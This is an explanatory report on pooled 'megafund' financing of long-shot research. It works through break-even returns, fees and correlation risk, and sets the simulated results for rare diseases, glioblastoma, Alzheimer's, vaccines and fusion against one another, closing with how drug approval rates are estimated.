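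## What must be true for a pool to earn a market-rate return?

Tranches and guarantees divide a pool's earnings among investors, but if the projects earn too little, someone will get less than they expected. To attract people who invest for profit, a pool must offer a *market-rate return*, the return they could expect elsewhere for bearing similar risk. Savona and colleagues treat a market-rate return as the main test of any fund for long shots, because investors who put profit first far outnumber those who would accept a lower return for a good cause.

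### What investors could earn elsewhere

The market rate depends on the risk. In 2026 projections for a Nebraska state police pension plan, the consulting firm Aon expected safer bonds to return 5.0% a year with a volatility of 5.0%, and global shares to return 7.5% with a volatility of 16.1%. For private equity, which means stakes in companies that no stock exchange lists, it expected 10.2% with a volatility of 20.0%. What a pool of long shots must earn therefore depends on the risk that remains after pooling. (In the capital asset pricing model, the standard theory of required returns, only the part of that risk shared with the whole market counts.)

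The 253 American public pension plans in Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026) assume an average return of 6.9% a year, and have averaged 8.69% over the past ten years. Investors in venture capital funds expect about 20% a year after fees, according to Holloway's *Exits and Returns*. That is ambitious, since an index of American venture funds returned 17.57% a year even over a good ten-year period, according to Pipeline Road's *Venture Capital Returns*.

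To satisfy a pension plan, a megafund would more realistically need to return about 10% than 6.9%. The 6.9% target is an average over everything the plan owns, including its bonds, but a fund that ties up money in experimental drugs for a decade would compete with the plan's private equity. The Nebraska plan's target is also 6.90%, and Aon expects its private equity to return 10.2%.

The 150-drug pool has an expected return of 11.9%, but it is less clear whether that is enough for its risk. Lo (2021), in *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?*, gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.02 for one drug and 0.34 for the pool, and expects many more investors to want the pool. But Lo gives a higher ratio, 0.54, for the S&P 500 from 1990 to 2008. On these figures, the pool would need about 370 independent drugs, costing $74 billion, to match the stock market. Lo also subtracts almost nothing for the risk-free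 return when calculating the pool's ratio, which would fall to 0.23 at a risk-free return of 4%. However, the pool would look far better than shares if each possible result were annualised before averaging.

### The break-even condition

Lo writes the expected value of a drug project as:

expected net present value = present value of profits × chance of success − costs

Let p be the chance of success, V the payoff, C the cost, T the wait in years and r the annual return that investors require. A payoff of V after T years is worth V/(1 + r)^T today, so the project is worth funding if pV/(1 + r)^T is at least C. Rearranging gives:

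p × V/C ≥ (1 + r)^T

The left side is the expected payoff per dollar invested, and the right side is what the dollar would have grown to elsewhere. Cho and colleagues use the same comparison to decide how to divide the Health of Nations Fund among types of drug. They set r at 9.045%, an estimate of the drug industry's average cost of capital.

In the 2012 example, a successful drug pays $12.3 billion after ten years, about 61.4 times its cost. With a 5% chance of success, the expected payoff is $3.07 per dollar invested. A dollar growing at 10% a year would become $2.59 over the same period, so the drug's expected return exceeds 10% a year, and its expected profit is worth about $37 million today. At a 4.2% chance of success (2.59/61.4), the drug would break even.

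The margin is thin. These are the pool's expected annual returns at other success rates, for the original wait and a longer one:

| Chance of success | Payoff after 10 years | Payoff after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.9% | 7.8% |
| 4% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| 3% | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| 2% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 1% | −4.8% | −3.2% |

A delay does as much damage as worse odds. If investors require 10%, a drug with a 5% chance of success can keep them waiting for about 11.8 years, so a delay of 21 months would use up the whole margin. The required return matters more as the wait grows, because it compounds. The next table gives the break-even success rate for the same cost and payoff:

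| Required annual return | 5-year wait | 10-year wait | 15-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| 15% | 3.3% | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 10.1% | 25.1% |

Pooling doesn't change the left side of the condition, so it can only help by reducing the return that investors require. Suppose they want 20% a year from a single drug but would accept 10% from a large pool. A drug that takes ten years to develop could then raise money alone if its success rate were above 10.1%, but would need a pool if the rate were between 4.2% and 10.1%. Below 4.2%, it couldn't raise money even in a pool.

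The $12.3 billion also assumes that the buyer wants a 10% annual return on ten years of $2 billion annual profits. A buyer who wanted 15% would pay only $10.0 billion, which would raise the fund's break-even success rate from 4.2% to 5.2%, just above the success rate in the example.

### The price of the projects

C includes whatever the fund pays for the right to develop a drug. In simulations by Cho and colleagues, the fund buys each project at an estimate of its fair value and borrows 70% of its capital, and its owners expect to earn 12.0% a year. Halving the value of approved drugs lowers this return only to 9.0%, and doubling the value leaves it at 12.0%. The return changes little because the price the fund pays for unfinished drugs rises and falls with the value of approved ones.

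That makes the fund look safer than it would be. If drug prices halved after the fund had bought its projects, its payoff would halve, but the amount it had paid for them would stay the same. In the 150-drug example, which has no debt, this would cut the expected return from 11.9% to 4.4%.

Cho and colleagues also varied the discount rates that set the purchase prices. Lowering the rates by 5.25 percentage points, to 2021 levels, made the projects more expensive and cut the owners' return from 12.0% to 8.6%. A megafund therefore does best when other investors are reluctant to buy. If several megafunds bid for the same drugs, they could push up prices and lose much of their return.

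### What else a pool needs

The break-even condition is about averages, so a pool can meet it and still be too risky if its projects are too few or too alike. Lo calculates that a pairwise correlation of 40%, apparently between hidden scores, would cut the 150-drug pool's chance of at least three successes from 98.2% to 56.1%. Some fields also offer little variety to buy. Lo and the nuclear engineer Dennis Whyte, writing in Issues in Science and Technology (2024), note that biotechnology companies work on many diseases while all fusion companies are trying to generate power. (Both are affiliated with a firm that advises on fusion investments.)

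The fund must also be able to pay for its projects until they finish. Parry estimates that about 40% of venture-funded American startups shut down prematurely, and that half of those would have found a buyer or listed their shares if the funding had continued. In Parry's model, venture funding is also biased against projects with long horizons. A megafund can avoid some of these closures by raising the money in advance, but the terms depend on interest rates at the time. In January 2021, A-rated bonds yielded 1.64%. Lo calculates that, at that yield, a promise to repay $36.9 billion in ten years would raise $31.3 billion, enough to buy all 150 drugs without any equity. At a yield of 5%, the same promise would raise only $22.6 billion.

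Successful projects need buyers. Parry finds that venture capital is less active in Britain than in the United States because opportunities to sell companies are more limited and financing is tighter, not because of the quality of the projects. Large drug companies routinely buy promising drugs from smaller ones. Lo and Whyte hope that oil and gas companies will do the same for fusion, but that market has yet to develop.

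They also want the fusion industry to agree on milestones like the phases of drug trials, such as a sustained plasma that produces more energy than it consumes. An independent party would have to be able to verify each milestone at a reasonable cost. Milestones would let different investors own a project at different stages. If the first owners require 20% a year for five years, then sell to cautious investors who require 8% a year for another five, a dollar has to grow to $3.66 over the ten years, compared with $6.19 if every owner required 20%. For the drug in the 2012 example, that would lower the break-even success rate from 10.1% to about 6%.

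Fees can easily use up the margin. In AVC's *Venture Fund Economics*, a $100 million fund spends $20 million on management fees, quadruples the $80 million it invests, and gives its managers a fifth of the profit. These charges cut the investors' return from 39.2% a year to 28.6%, which is still excellent. If the 150-drug fund spent a fifth of its capital on fees and gave away a fifth of its profit, its expected return would fall from 11.9% to about 8.0%, and the success rate needed for a 10% return would rise from 4.2% to 6.1%. Halving both charges would leave investors with about 10%. A fund this large could probably negotiate lower fees, but it would also need staff who could judge 150 drugs. Cho and colleagues state that their simulated returns are before fees.

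Strength in one area can offset weakness in another, but small shortfalls also add up. A two-year delay would cut the 150-drug pool's expected annual return from 11.9% to 9.8%. If the drugs also sold for 20% less than expected, the return would fall to 7.8%.

### Which projects need public money?

According to their summary in the *Practitioner's Digest*, Hull, Lo and Stein wanted to separate the long shots that private investors could fund from those that would need government support, at least at first. Savona and colleagues, who include Stein, cite the 2019 paper for the view that when the scale is enormous and the odds of success are very low, perhaps only a body with a social purpose, such as a government agency, can provide the capital and discipline.

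A project can meet the break-even condition and still need public support because the pool required to spread its risk is too large. A $200 million project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success after ten years would have to pay $519 billion if it succeeded to earn 10% a year on average. Even then, a fund would need thousands of such projects for a steady return. A government could take on that risk and expect to earn its money back, though few would want to justify a long run of failures to the public.

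Other projects return too little, however large the pool is. At a 3% success rate, the drug in the 2012 example returns 6.3% a year. For private investors to earn 10%, a government would have to pay about 29% of the cost without repayment. Savona and colleagues consider Alzheimer's treatments poor candidates for private bonds because the failure rate is extremely high and there are too few different approaches to spread the risk.

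Governments can support a pool in ways other than grants. Savona and colleagues suggest that they provide first-loss capital, accept a below-market return, or promise to buy the resulting products. The Israeli government invested alongside institutions in the privately managed Israel Life Sciences Fund, but agreed to be paid its return after they were paid theirs. Lo and Whyte recommend subsidies, loan guarantees and tax incentives for fusion.

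### Lead projects and backups

Savona and colleagues also describe a middle group of "ultra-long-shot" projects, which private investors might fund if a portfolio combined them with safer investments. They draw on *Dynamic R&D Investment Policies* (Childs and Triantis, 1999), which models how a company should divide its money among related projects as it learns more about them. In the model, the company may start several projects even if it can use only one in the end. It may then concentrate on a lead project and return to a backup if the lead disappoints.

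For example, suppose two designs for the same product cost $100 million each to develop. The lead has a 30% chance of working and the backup has an independent 20% chance. The company can wait for the lead's result before it starts on the backup, but this delays the backup by five years, so at a discount rate of 10% its cost and payoff are worth only 62% as much today. The expected profit depends on the plan and on the value of a product that works:

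| Plan | Product worth $600 million | Product worth $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Lead only | $80 million | $350 million |
| Lead first, backup if it fails | $89 million | $437 million |
| Both at once | $64 million | $460 million |

Holding the backup in reserve is better for the less valuable product, because the company often avoids paying for it. For the more valuable product, the delay costs more than the company saves. A project can switch between lead and backup as results come in. Childs and Triantis find that when the budget is too tight to speed up one project while developing others, a company with a clear leader should usually shelve the backup and accelerate the leader. Competition from other firms makes parallel development more attractive early on and less attractive later.

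Savona and colleagues adapt this into a portfolio of riskier leads, less risky backups and perhaps government bonds. The safer holdings preserve money for later stages, so a promising lead is less likely to stop for lack of cash. In the 1999 model, by contrast, a backup is valuable because it might replace the lead. Savona and colleagues acknowledge that the safer holdings lower the expected return, and that a fund would need detailed calculations to check whether the lower volatility justified this.

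Suppose the 150-drug fund bought only 100 drugs and put the other $10 billion in bonds that paid 4% a year. Its expected return would fall from 11.9% to 9.8%, and its chance of losing money would rise from 1.8% to 3.7% because it would have fewer chances of a success. But its losses would be much smaller. With one success, the mixed fund would lose about 10% of its capital, while the original fund would lose 59%. With no successes, the mixed fund would still have about half its money. Investors could get this protection by buying the bonds themselves, so the fund has little reason to hold them unless its projects will need the cash.

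## In which research fields do the numbers work?

Researchers have simulated pools for cancer, rare diseases, brain tumours, Alzheimer's disease, vaccines and fusion energy. Their headline figures are hard to compare because the simulated funds differ in size and structure, and the researchers annualise returns in different ways. A simpler test is to compare the success rate the researchers assumed with the rate needed to earn 10% a year, which the break-even condition gives from a project's cost, wait and payoff.

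### Rare diseases

In the United States, a disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people. There are more than 7,000 such diseases, and Lo points out that together they affect about 30 million Americans, more than cancer does.

In 2014, Fagnan and colleagues simulated a rare-disease fund that held 16 compounds and raised $575 million, about a fiftieth of what the 150-drug pool would cost. The owners earned an average of 13.4% a year when the fund borrowed part of its money and 11.8% when it didn't. Lo later suggested that $400–500 million and 10 to 20 drugs could be enough.

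A small pool of rare-disease drugs can work mainly because these drugs succeed more often. Scientists understand the causes of many of these diseases fairly well, and the government offers developers special incentives. The chance that 16 independent drugs all fail is 1% if each has a 25% chance of success, but 44% if each has a 5% chance.

The drugs are also cheaper to test. The $75 million drug in Kumar and colleagues' example has a 25% chance of approval but would need only a 13.7% chance to earn 10% a year, so that chance could fall by almost half before the investment missed its target. The drug in the 2012 example has a much smaller margin, with a 5% chance of approval when it needs 4.2%.

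Lo also argues that rare diseases differ so much that one drug's result barely helps predict another's. That is plausible if the drugs correct unrelated genetic faults, but less so if they deliver genes by the same method. With a hidden correlation of 0.2 between trial results, the chance that all 16 drugs fail rises from 1% to about 8%. Lo and Siah assumed that correlation for their later fund, and its owners earned 11.0% a year.

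Price is probably the assumption that matters most. The drug in the example earns $150 million a year, or $150,000 per patient if 1,000 people take it. With the same odds of success, its expected return would fall below 10% a year if its annual income were less than about $82 million. A pool of rare-disease drugs spreads the scientific risk well, but all the drugs depend on insurers and governments continuing to pay very high prices.

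### Glioblastoma and charitable money

Glioblastoma is the most common malignant brain tumour in adults, and most patients die within two years. In *Accelerating glioblastoma therapeutics via venture philanthropy* (2021), Siah, Xu, Lo and colleagues simulated a pool of 20 glioblastoma drugs, using estimates from experts at the National Brain Tumor Society, a charity. The drugs were at different stages of development and worked in different ways. The pool had an expected return of 14.9% a year and a 79% chance of at least one approval within ten years. If the drugs were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 79% chance for the pool would mean a 7.5% chance of approval for each drug.

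Part of the appeal is an existing trial, GBM AGILE, which tests several drugs against one shared control group, so each developer needs fewer patients. But none of the first three drugs to finish in that trial (regorafenib, VAL-083 and paxalisib) met its main goal. Three failures are unsurprising if each drug has a 7.5% chance of success, but they don't support that estimate.

A charity that invests instead of giving grants can spend any proceeds on more research. It can also accept worse terms than private investors would. Suppose a fund spends $1 billion on 20 drugs that succeed or fail independently, each with a 10% chance of paying $800 million after eight years. The table compares a fund with only private money to one in which a charity provides $300 million. The charity gets its money back only after the private investors have recovered their $700 million, and it takes no profit.

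| | Private money only | With $300 million from a charity |
|---|---|---|
| Private investors' expected annual return | 6.1% | 9.0% |
| Chance that private investors lose money | 39% | 12% |
| Average amount the charity gets back | – | $210 million |

The charity loses $90 million on average (before counting what the money could have earned elsewhere), and in return its $300 million attracts $700 million of private money. The fund should produce two approved drugs on average with or without the charity, but the charity's money makes investors more likely to pay for the trials at all.

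Pooling protects investors less if the drugs tend to fail together. These drugs could, because all of them have to treat the same kind of tumour and many have to get from the blood into the brain. With a hidden correlation of 0.2 between trial results, the chance that every drug fails and the private investors lose everything rises from 12% to about 28%.

### Alzheimer's disease

In 2013, Lo and colleagues drafted a pool of 49 Alzheimer's projects that had a poor expected return even when they treated the projects as independent. The version they published in 2014 has 64 projects that each take 13 years and cost $600 million, for a total of $38.4 billion. A successful drug is worth $12.3 billion, as in the 2012 example.

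Two of the authors, the neuroscientist Kenneth Kosik and Carole Ho of the biotechnology company Genentech, rated the projects. They gave the highest chances of success, 11–15%, to 12 antibodies against amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Six drugs that block β-secretase, an enzyme that helps produce amyloid, got 6–10%, and the other 46 projects got 1–5%. They also rated how closely each pair of projects was related, which gave hidden correlations from 0.1 to 0.9.

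With these ratings, the pool's expected return was −14.3% a year with a volatility of 33.4%, and there was a 13% chance that every project would fail. This return comes from annualising each result before averaging, which gives heavy weight to the chance of losing everything. But averaging first also gives a low return. At the midpoint of each range, the average chance of success is 5.3%, so the pool can expect three or four successes worth about $42 billion in total. That is a return of 0.7% a year on $38.4 billion.

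Each project would need a 16.8% chance of success to earn 10% a year, which is higher than even the antibodies had. The 13-year wait is a large part of the problem. If the same drugs took eight years, each would need about a 10.5% chance.

Using the experts' correlations, Lo and colleagues calculated annual returns of −6.0% or +4.2% in the 2013 draft, depending on the method, and neither would attract many investors.

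#### The return to taxpayers

Governments might still want the pool, because they pay for much of the care that Alzheimer's patients need. Lo and colleagues estimated how much an effective drug would save Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes for older people and people on low incomes. Over 30 years, a drug that delayed the disease by five years would save $1.5 trillion, and one that slowed its progress would save $813 billion.

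With the experts' ratings, those savings gave taxpayers an expected return of 16.0% or 10.6% a year after inflation. When only ten years of savings were counted, both returns were slightly negative, so a government would have to care about budgets several decades away. The calculation doesn't appear to subtract what the insurance programmes would pay for the drug.

#### What has changed since 2014

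The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since approved three antibodies against amyloid: aducanumab in 2021 (its maker abandoned it in 2024), lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. All three belong to the group that Kosik and Ho rated most promising and most closely correlated. But three other amyloid antibodies (solanezumab, crenezumab and gantenerumab) failed in phase 3 trials, so even closely related drugs had mixed results. The β-secretase blockers did fail together, and companies stopped trials of at least five between 2017 and 2019.

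The approvals don't make the private pool much more attractive. They improve the odds for similar antibodies, but those antibodies would compete for the same patients, while Lo and colleagues valued every success at $12.3 billion no matter how many there were. The approvals also provide little evidence about whether the 38 projects aimed at something other than amyloid will succeed.

The benefit to taxpayers looks smaller than in the 2014 scenarios. In the slower-progress scenario, the share of patients who move from mild to moderate disease each year falls from 45% to 10%, whereas lecanemab slowed decline by 27% over 18 months in its main trial. Even so, savings of about $143 billion, less than a tenth of the $1.5 trillion, would give taxpayers an expected return of 10% a year if outcomes are averaged before the return is calculated. But lecanemab's list price at launch was $26,500 a year,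 so treating half a million people would cost about $13 billion annually before discounts. At that price, a modestly effective drug could easily cost the insurance programmes more than it saved them.

### Vaccines for emerging infections

Vaccines are much more likely to succeed than Alzheimer's drugs, but their financial result is much worse. In *Financing Vaccines for Global Health Security*, Vu, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) simulated a fund with 141 early vaccine projects against nine diseases, including Zika, Lassa fever and Marburg virus. Each project takes five years and costs $250 million, so the fund needs $35.25 billion. The hidden correlation is 0.5 between vaccines for the same disease and 0.1 between vaccines for different diseases.

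Each vaccine has a 32% chance of getting through phase 2, after which governments might stockpile it for emergencies. This differs from full approval, so the odds aren't strictly comparable with those for drugs. On average, the fund would produce about 46 successes. But Vu and colleagues estimate that a successful vaccine would earn only about $1 million a year, which makes it worth $7.6 million. The expected return is −61.1% a year, a loss of 99% over five years.

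Pooling has reduced risk as expected, with volatility of only 4.0%, but the result is a very predictable, nearly total loss. Better science wouldn't help much, because even if all 141 vaccines succeeded, they would be worth about $1.1 billion and the fund would still lose 97% of its money.

#### Why the revenue is so low

Vu and colleagues estimated sales from the chance of an outbreak, the size of past outbreaks, a multiplier for public alarm, and the price per dose. For Marburg, they assumed a 12% chance of an outbreak each year and sales of 1,000 doses at $1.97, giving expected sales of about $200 a year. Their fund's 19 Marburg projects would cost $4.75 billion. The other vaccines are priced at up to $46.12 a dose. By comparison, 11 of the 12 cancer drugs that the FDA approved in 2012 cost more than $100,000 a year, according to DIA Global Forum's *The Challenging Economics of Vaccine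 Development in the Age of COVID-19*.

Even the $7.6 million figure looks too high. If 46 successful vaccines earned $1 million each, they would bring in $46 million, but estimated sales for all nine diseases total only $7.7 million a year. Several vaccines for the same disease would have to share its market.

However, past outbreaks are a poor guide to which vaccines will be most valuable. The estimate for SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, was $37,800 a year. Vu and colleagues finished their paper in March 2020, as another coronavirus was spreading around the world. Pfizer reported $36.8 billion of revenue from its COVID-19 vaccine for 2021, more than the whole fund would have cost. A pool that owned the right vaccine before a pandemic could do extremely well, but nobody knows how often that would happen, so an investor can't easily put a price on the possibility.

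Barberio et al. (2022), whose authors also include Lo, simulated a pool of 120 vaccines for 11 diseases, including a hypothetical new one. The vaccines were based on messenger RNA, the technology behind Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. The pool still lost 6.0% a year on average. The return depended more on the price per dose than on the odds of success or the size of the pool.

#### What it would take to fix it

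A successful vaccine would have to be worth $772 million for the fund to break even, about 100 times its estimated value, and about $1.24 billion for the fund to earn 10% a year. Vu and colleagues calculated that even with a government guarantee to absorb losses of up to half the capital, the expected return would still be −12.6% a year, compared with −61.1% without it. The government would almost certainly pay the full $17.6 billion, whereas a guarantor of the cancer fund in the earlier example usually paid nothing.

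Governments could instead promise to buy the vaccines. If they committed $150 million a year for 15 years to each successful vaccine, each would be worth $1.14 billion and the fund would earn about 8% a year. With 46 successes, governments would owe $6.9 billion a year. Vu and colleagues also suggest a subscription, through which the G7 countries could cover the whole development cost for $12.08 per person per year over five years, or $7.45 over ten. Making and storing the vaccines would cost extra. Vu and colleagues (2022) argue in the published version that such arrangements could close the gap now that governments have lived through a pandemic.

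Governments may not need so many projects, however. With the assumed correlation, the pool's 28 Zika vaccines have about an 89% chance of producing at least one success, while ten would have a 78% chance. The other 18 add 11 percentage points and cost $4.5 billion.

### Fusion energy

Fusion is the hardest field to assess because no company has yet sold fusion power. In the MIT thesis *Financing Fusion Energy*, Halem proposed that a single holding company own many fusion projects and raise money through several tranches of debt and equity, with governments and charities providing first-loss capital. Alhamdan, Halem, Lo, Whyte and others published a later version in 2023.

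The fund would own companies with different reactor designs, along with suppliers of parts any fusion plant might need. It could also sell technologies with uses outside fusion. Those sales would bring in some money before any reactor worked, and would diversify the fund better than another reactor design would, because they don't depend on fusion succeeding. Simulations of the fund produced positive returns and few defaults, according to MIT Sloan's press release *MIT researchers* (2023).

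That result is hard to weigh because fusion has no track record from which to estimate the odds of success. Lo and Whyte themselves wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that risk in fields such as fusion cannot be measured because of "unknown unknowns." If they are right, the simulated default rate mostly reflects the odds the researchers chose.

One way to estimate a project's odds of success is to compare investment in it with its potential benefits. A study of Europe's energy system, described by MIT, modelled how much money fusion could save and compared that with actual investment. Low investment relative to the possible savings suggests that investors expect a low chance of success, and the implied chance was below 20% in most cases. Investors may also hold back for other reasons, such as doubts about how much of the savings they would receive, so the true odds could be higher.

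#### Are rival reactors independent bets?

Halem sees the variety of reactor designs as a strength of the fund. Some companies hold the hot fuel in place with magnets, while others compress a small pellet of it, often with lasers. A problem with one company's lasers needn't affect another's magnets. But magnetic designs receive 70% of private fusion funding worldwide, according to Fusion for Energy (2025), the body that manages the European Union's part in the international fusion project ITER. Among private companies in the EU, however, 69% of funding goes to designs that compress the fuel. A fund could spread its money more evenly than the industry does, but it might have to buy less promising companies to do so.

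Different fusion designs also share several obstacles. Most need materials that can survive years of radiation, and all need permission to operate and have to compete with solar, wind and other sources of power. If those sources become cheap enough before fusion is ready, every design could work and still lose money.

Suppose a fund owns 20 fusion plant designs, each with a 10% chance of commercial success. If they are independent, the chance of at least one success is 88%. Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that any fusion plant can ever compete on price, and that each design has a 20% chance of success if so. Each design still has a 10% chance overall, and the correlation between any two outcomes is only 0.11, but the chance of at least one success falls to 49%. Adding more designs cannot raise it above 50%.

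A government might provide the first-loss capital by agreeing to absorb the first $2 billion of losses. If one success is enough to prevent any loss, this promise costs the government about $240 million on average when the designs are independent and about $1 billion when they face the shared obstacle.

#### How much money fusion needs

Private investment in fusion has grown quickly since the megafund proposal. In 2025, 53 private fusion companies had total funding of $9.7 billion, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, including $2.64 billion raised in the year to July 2025, according to the Actuaries Institute. A year later, 56 companies had $14.2 billion, including a record $4.48 billion raised in the latest year, according to Live in the Future's (2026) account of the Fusion Industry Association's 2026 survey.

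Much of this money goes to four firms, while the median company gets about $23 million a year, according to Live in the Future. Commonwealth Fusion Systems alone has raised about $3 billion, according to ImpactAlpha's *As fusion energy advances, so does its capital stack*. That is about a fifth of the industry's total. A "fusion index" that followed the market would therefore be largely a bet on a few companies, and especially on magnets.

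The companies say they need another $77 billion to reach pilot plants, or about $1.4 billion each. At a 10% chance of success and a 15-year wait, a successful company would have to be worth about $57 billion for investors to earn 10% a year, not counting the cost of building commercial plants. An energy company could conceivably be worth that much, but a fund backing 20 designs would need around $27 billion, nearly as much as the 150-drug pool, and would have far fewer chances at a success.

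The odds for fusion should become easier to judge in the next few years. According to the Actuaries Institute, Commonwealth plans for its SPARC reactor to produce more energy in 2027 than its fuel absorbs. Success would raise the value of other magnetic designs, and a serious failure would probably lower it.

### Broad fields can mislead

The Health of Nations simulation by Cho and colleagues covers eight broad areas of medicine. When the fund divides its drug money equally among them, the expected number of approvals is 6.1 for diseases of the urinary and reproductive systems, 4.6 for infectious diseases, 2.8 for diseases of the nervous system and 1.8 for cancer. To maximize expected return, Cho and colleagues put more money into infectious diseases and diseases of the nervous system than the equal split does.

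That seems to conflict with the results for vaccines and Alzheimer's, which belong to those two areas, but the averages combine diseases that differ widely. An antibiotic or an epilepsy drug may have patients every year, while a Marburg vaccine may go unused for a decade. An investor needs the numbers for the specific disease, and those are often much less reliable than the average.

A more basic problem with using this simulation to choose fields is that the fund buys each project at its estimated fair value, which is the project's expected future income discounted at a chosen rate. A buyer who pays that price will earn roughly the chosen rate on average, whatever the disease. The simulation can therefore show how steady the fund's return might be, but it can't show that a field pays more than investors require.

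Choosing fields makes little difference. The mix with the highest expected return earns the owners 12.5% a year, compared with 12.0% for the equal split. The gap is small partly because Cho and colleagues let each category's share move by at most two percentage points.

### How independent is the evidence?

Lo is an author of every simulation in the table below, and most of them use correlated hidden scores, so a mistake in that method could affect the results for several fields at once.

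The correlations involve a good deal of judgment. For Alzheimer's projects, Lo and colleagues converted a rating of "high" to a correlation of 0.8 in the 2013 draft and 0.9 in the published version. For vaccines, Vu and colleagues used 0.5. These choices may be reasonable, but none comes from measured results in its field.

Some of the researchers also have a financial interest in the idea. Lo helped found BridgeBio, and three of the vaccine authors, including Lo, list an affiliation with the consulting firm QLS Advisors. Cho and colleagues suggest that better risk models could help launch a megafund, and they name as a supplier QLS Technologies, a company listed among their own affiliations.

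Still, the group has published discouraging results, including a 99% loss on vaccines, that researchers who only wanted to promote megafunds would be unlikely to report. The same method gives good results for rare diseases but not for vaccines because the costs, odds and prices are so different. Anyone can check those inputs with the break-even condition.

Two independent studies support parts of the method, but neither tests whether a rare-disease fund would earn 13.4%. Yang and colleagues were outside the MIT group, but they started from the same 150-project example, and one of them worked at Insilico Medicine, which sells the kind of computer-based drug testing that their paper recommends. Liang and colleagues applied a similar hidden-score model to venture capital and found, in agreement with the theory, that correlation leaves the average number of successes unchanged but makes very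 large numbers of successes more likely.

### The fields compared

The table includes the cancer megafund and the ovarian cancer study for comparison. The returns for Alzheimer's and vaccines are averages of individually annualised results. The success rate for rare diseases comes from Kumar and colleagues' example.

| Field | Pool | Chance of success per project | Correlation assumed | Expected annual return | Assumption that matters most |
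|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 16 drugs, $575 million | 25% | Close to none | 13.4% with debt, 11.8% without | Very high prices per patient |
| Glioblastoma | 20 drugs | About 7.5% | – | 14.9% | Experts' estimates of the odds |
| Cancer, early stage | 200 drugs, $5 billion | About 50% to reach phase 2 | 0.2 between valuations, none between trial results | 8.9% with debt | Independent trial results |
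| Ovarian cancer | 25 drugs | 12.6% | 0.1 to 0.9, from physicians' ratings | 8.5% | How closely the drugs are related |
| Alzheimer's disease | 64 drugs, $38.4 billion | About 5% | 0.1 to 0.9 between hidden scores | −14.3% | Low odds and a 13-year wait |
| Emerging infections | 141 vaccines, $35.25 billion | 32% to complete phase 2 | 0.1 or 0.5 between hidden scores | −61.1% | Price and number of doses sold |
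| Fusion energy | Many companies and suppliers | Unknown | – | Positive | Whether any design can compete on price |

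## How are the odds and payoffs estimated, and how wrong can they be?

The case for a pool can depend on a difference of one percentage point in the chance of success. The drug in the 2012 example has a 5% chance of success and needs a 4.2% chance for an expected return of 10% a year. Published estimates of the chance that a drug entering human trials will win approval range from below 7% to above 20%. Three of these estimates (6.7%, 13.8% and 20.8%) come from databases run by the same company, Citeline.

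### Counting past trials

The usual method is to estimate the chance of passing each stage and multiply. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* does this with Citeline's data for 2014–2023. It reports that 47% of programmes got through phase 1, 28% through phase 2 and 55% through phase 3, and that regulators approved 92% of those that applied:

0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 = 6.7%

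This phase-by-phase method needs complete records. Suppose 100 drugs enter phase 1, 60 go on to phase 2, 30 to phase 3, and 18 win approval. The three rates are 60%, 50% and 60%, which multiply to the correct 18%. If the phase 2 records of ten drugs that reached phase 3 are missing, an analyst sees only 50 drugs enter phase 2 and only 20 of those go on to phase 3, but still sees 18 of the 30 drugs in phase 3 win approval. The rates become 50%, 40% and 60%, which multiply to 12%.

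Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, traced each drug's path instead. If a drug had records for phases 1 and 3, they assumed it had passed phase 2 and filled in the gap. From 41,040 paths of industry-sponsored drugs between 2000 and 2015, they got a success rate of 13.8%. The phase-by-phase method gave 6.9% on the same data. The standard error of the 13.8% is only 0.2 percentage points, so the choice of method mattered far more than the luck of the sample. (In a *Corrigendum* later that year, they also replaced some phase 2 and phase 3 rates that were wrong because of a formatting problem in Excel.)

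The path method can't count failures that nobody recorded. If another 50 drugs had failed phase 1 unseen, the true rate in the example would be 18 out of 150, or 12%, but the method would still give 18%. Missing results are common. In the trial data that Conter and Ion used, 45% of completed trials had a positive outcome, 9% had a negative one, and a third had no known outcome. Counting only the positive and negative outcomes would give a success rate of more than 80%. Citeline acknowledges in its *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) that the results depend on what companies disclose and when.

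Unfinished projects also make the odds hard to estimate. In *Factors Affecting Combination Trial Success (FACTS)*, a survey of early trials of drug combinations, only two of 113 combinations (1.8%) had won approval, but others were still in development. After allowing for their remaining chances, the estimated approval rate was 12.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 25.5%.

Leaving out unfinished projects can also mislead. Wong and colleagues found that phase 2 trials ended 8.1 months sooner when the drug went no further, so a recent batch of finished projects may contain too many failures. Their own method, by contrast, makes success rates in the latest years look too high, because it counts a drug as a failure only 360 to 900 days after its last trial.

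### Why published rates differ

| Estimate | Period | One project is | Phase 1 to approval | Cancer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, tracing paths | 2000–2015 | One drug for one disease | 13.8% | 3.4% |
| Wong and colleagues, lead disease only | 2000–2015 | One drug for its lead disease | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Conter and Ion | About three decades, to 2024 | One drug for one disease | 20.8% | 8.4% |
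| Norstella | 2014–2023 | One development programme | 6.7% | 4.7% |

Conter and Ion also estimate a drug's chance of going from preclinical work to approval at 8.3% for all drugs and 3.7% for cancer drugs. They record the highest phase that each drug reached for each disease in the United States, the European Union or Japan, and exclude projects still under way. They multiply phase rates too, but every rate uses the same set of projects, so the intermediate counts cancel and leave approvals divided by starts. The preclinical figures are probably too high, since companies have little reason to announce a molecule that failed in the laboratory.

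Conter and Ion's 20.8% is higher than Norstella's 6.7% partly because it includes data from the 1990s, when approval rates were much higher. According to Norstella, the share of programmes that passed phase 1 fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in the latest three years, partly because companies now stop weak drugs sooner. The choice of countries explains less of the gap, since Conter and Ion's rate for the United States alone is still 17.5%.

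The gap is even wider for some diseases. Citeline's longer version of the Norstella analysis gives respiratory drugs a 4.5% chance, the lowest of any field, while Conter and Ion give them 22.5%. Sampling error alone can't explain a difference that large, so an investor buying respiratory drugs would have to find out what each database counted.

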